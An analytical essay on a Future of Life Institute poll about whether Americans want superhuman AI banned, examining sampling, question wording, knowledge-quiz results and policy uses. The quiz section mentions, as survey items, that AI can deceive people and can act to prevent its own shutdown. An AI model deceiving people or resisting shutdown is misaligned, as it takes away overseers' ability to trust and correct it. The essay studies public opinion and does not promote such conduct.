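Some of these figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The 34% comes from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. The fourth row was calculated by subtraction. For expert-level AI, Bryson Gillette's summary gives the combined total of the last two rows as "just under 1-in-10", but its detailed results give 17%.

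On a separate question, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. This last result is easy to confuse with the headline figure, which is also 64%.

### People in and out of the sample

Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in an institute press release that AI developers had not asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable. "We did – and they think it’s unacceptable," he added. But the survey covered only American adults, who cannot give permission for everyone else. It also chose people at random from a panel, which leaves out anyone who never joined it.

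Young adults may be less opposed to developing superhuman AI than older adults. People aged 18 to 34 make up 39% of those who accept its development under current conditions, while people aged 55 and over make up 45% of those who do not. But these figures show the age makeup of each camp, not how each age group answered. A better survey would ask the same questions of a worldwide sample that includes teenagers. It would also ask which powers people in 2150 should still have and whether digital minds' interests should count.

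### Information and stability

Bryson Gillette tested respondents with 16 questions about what AI can do. Twenty-four percent got at least 12 right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got 7 or fewer. Most knew that AI can recommend films and cannot feel genuine emotions. Just under half knew that it can deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent a shutdown. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI never developed, or developed only once it is safe, compared with 64% of middle scorers and 49% of low scorers.

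This suggests that the majority view was not a product of ignorance, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more cautious. High scorers were also older and more likely to be white and to have a degree. Someone who already believes that AI deceives people and resists shutdown gets two questions right and has two reasons to worry, so the test partly measures worry. Self-rated knowledge suggests the opposite relationship, since 36% of those who accepted current development claimed advanced or expert knowledge.

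Some low scorers may have answered without paying attention. They were less likely than high scorers to call extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (48% vs. 79%), but also less likely to call abundance a good reason to develop it (54% vs. 71%). Leaving out all the low scorers would raise the headline figure to about 66%.

The pollster interviewed each person once, so the survey gives no evidence about whether their answers would stay the same over time. The institute believes this was the first large public survey on the subject, but Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported a similar 63% for preventing superintelligence in 2023. The pollster would need to interview the same people again after six months to measure how stable their answers are.

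Some respondents should also hear arguments from both sides before answering. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation did something similar with 1,202 adults in summer 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI. Support for regulation can therefore hold after people hear a counterargument, though support for a ban on superintelligence might be weaker.

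### Adaptation

Of the adults surveyed, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, but 67% expected someone to develop it. At least 31% (64 + 67 − 100) must therefore have expected something they did not want, which means they had not adjusted their wishes to their expectations.

Others may have adjusted their preferences to fit what they expect to happen. In a survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025), those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development, though their enthusiasm could also have led them to expect it. Attachment to the status quo could also inflate the opposition, since 27% of the opponents had never used AI tools. The pollster could check for both effects by publishing people's preferences alongside their expectations, and by asking half the sample to imagine that superhuman AI had existed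 safely for fifty years and say whether they would want to switch it off.

### Influence by the sponsor and by AI

The sponsor campaigns for a prohibition, so the wording matters. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI that included both enormous benefits and extreme risks. They also read that many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which makes the danger seem more urgent. Few respondents seem to have believed this, because few expected such a fast transition. If the questionnaire followed the order of the report, respondents had also just considered extinction when they reached the headline question.

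Other organisations have found similar worries. In an October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% of 2,519 adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 25.5% considered it very or extremely beneficial. The institute therefore probably did not create the concern, but only an experiment could show how many points its wording added. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied how human-like AI sounded in briefing packets and asked people about loss of human control before and after they read them. A pollster could similarly compare a description by the institute with one by an AI company.

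The survey cannot show whether AI systems influenced anyone's opinion. Among people who accepted current development of superhuman AI, 42% used AI tools every day, but enthusiasts may use them more. Fake respondents are unlikely to have created the majority opposed. Opposition among real respondents would be only 50% if 28% of all responses were fakes that chose one of the two cautious answers. Researchers could check for fakes by interviewing part of the sample face to face.

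### Whether the options give a majority

The 64% combines the 34% who want scientists to confirm that superhuman AI is safe before anyone builds it with the 30% who would object even then. If scientists did confirm it, the 34% and everyone who chose a less cautious answer, about 66% in total, might allow development. The same data therefore show a majority against building superhuman AI now and a possible majority for allowing it later.

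Press reports made this less clear. Fortune (2025) reported that 64% agreed nobody should develop superintelligence until it is "provably safe and controllable", without mentioning those who would never allow it. The institute's press release gave the condition as "scientific agreement", which is closer to the Statement than to the answer Bryson Gillette describes.

"Only once safe" probably beats every other answer one-on-one. It would win by about 66 to 30 against "never" and by 64 to about 32 against anything less cautious. This assumes that everyone treats it as a compromise between the extremes, and not everyone does. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, who said he would have kept quiet if it had simply read "never". He objected to "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would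 continue. Thezvi doubts that Ball would have kept quiet. A pollster could avoid guessing at people's preferences by asking them to rank the answers.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible". That 5% is a plausible measure of enthusiasm for speed, since Gallup found that 9% wanted the government to put fast development ahead of safety rules. But the other 95% include people who would leave development to normal business processes and people with no clear view. On a different question, 39% of low scorers supported unrestricted development, and those supporters alone make up nearly 6% of the sample.

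### What idealization would add

The 72% among high scorers is not a reliable estimate of what the whole public would think if it knew more. People can score well on a quiz about current AI and still be far from fully informed, and high scorers differ from other people in more than knowledge.

The 34% have already said what information would change their answer. For them, idealization would add only a verdict on whether superhuman AI is safe, and scientists can investigate that without modelling anyone's mind. Idealization could matter more for the 30% who said "never". They may fear an accident, or they may object to machines replacing human judgement even if the machines are safe. The pollster could ask them directly whether they would still say "never" after proof of safety, and why.

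### What the result can be used for

The Future of Life Institute calls the result a "clear mandate" to advance cautiously, which is more modest than a mandate for a permanent ban. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, national agencies a close second and AI companies fourth. Treating the poll as binding would therefore conflict with respondents' preference for leaving the decision to others.

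| Possible use | Does the survey support it? | What decides this |
|---|---|---|
| Binding prohibition | No | Options: only 30% chose "never". A survey also gives citizens no right to take part |
| Temporary block pending further consultation | Yes, provisionally and within the United States | Options: 64% oppose development before it is safe, and refusing is easier to undo than allowing |
| Demand that developers justify themselves | Yes | Who was asked: one country's majority can show that permission is missing, though it cannot grant permission for others |
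| Evidence for legislators | Yes, if they see the 30–34 split and know who paid | Information and stability: the result holds at most levels of knowledge, but nobody has tested whether individuals keep their views |
| Mandate for one long-run arrangement | No | Options: the headline question did not compare human control, shared rule and handover |

Tegmark's 2017 questionnaire asked who should control superintelligence, but its respondents were self-selected. A mandate would require asking a random sample that question, as well as several safeguards that no survey can provide.

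Reasonable people could disagree most about the temporary block. Someone who thinks the burden of proof lies with those who impose a grave risk could act on the 64% now. Someone else could reply that a block also imposes burdens, and that justifying them takes an independent survey with repeat interviews, not one online interview with wording a campaigner paid for. The September 2026 polls do not settle this, because their results are more consistent on slowing AI than on stopping it. The case for acting now seems slightly better if the block covers only superintelligence and expires unless legislators renew it. Such a block would delay little if superintelligence is far off, and there may be no time for a second survey if it is close.

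The 34% and the 30% can be counted together as a majority for a permanent ban only by assuming that nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe. That forecast may be right, but the 34% never endorsed it. Thezvi doubts that such proof is possible, but would accept a low enough risk instead.

Someone who applies the all-affected principle strictly might reject even the temporary block, because it could delay cures for people abroad whom nobody asked. But nobody has asked them about letting American companies go ahead either, and they would share the risk if that happened.
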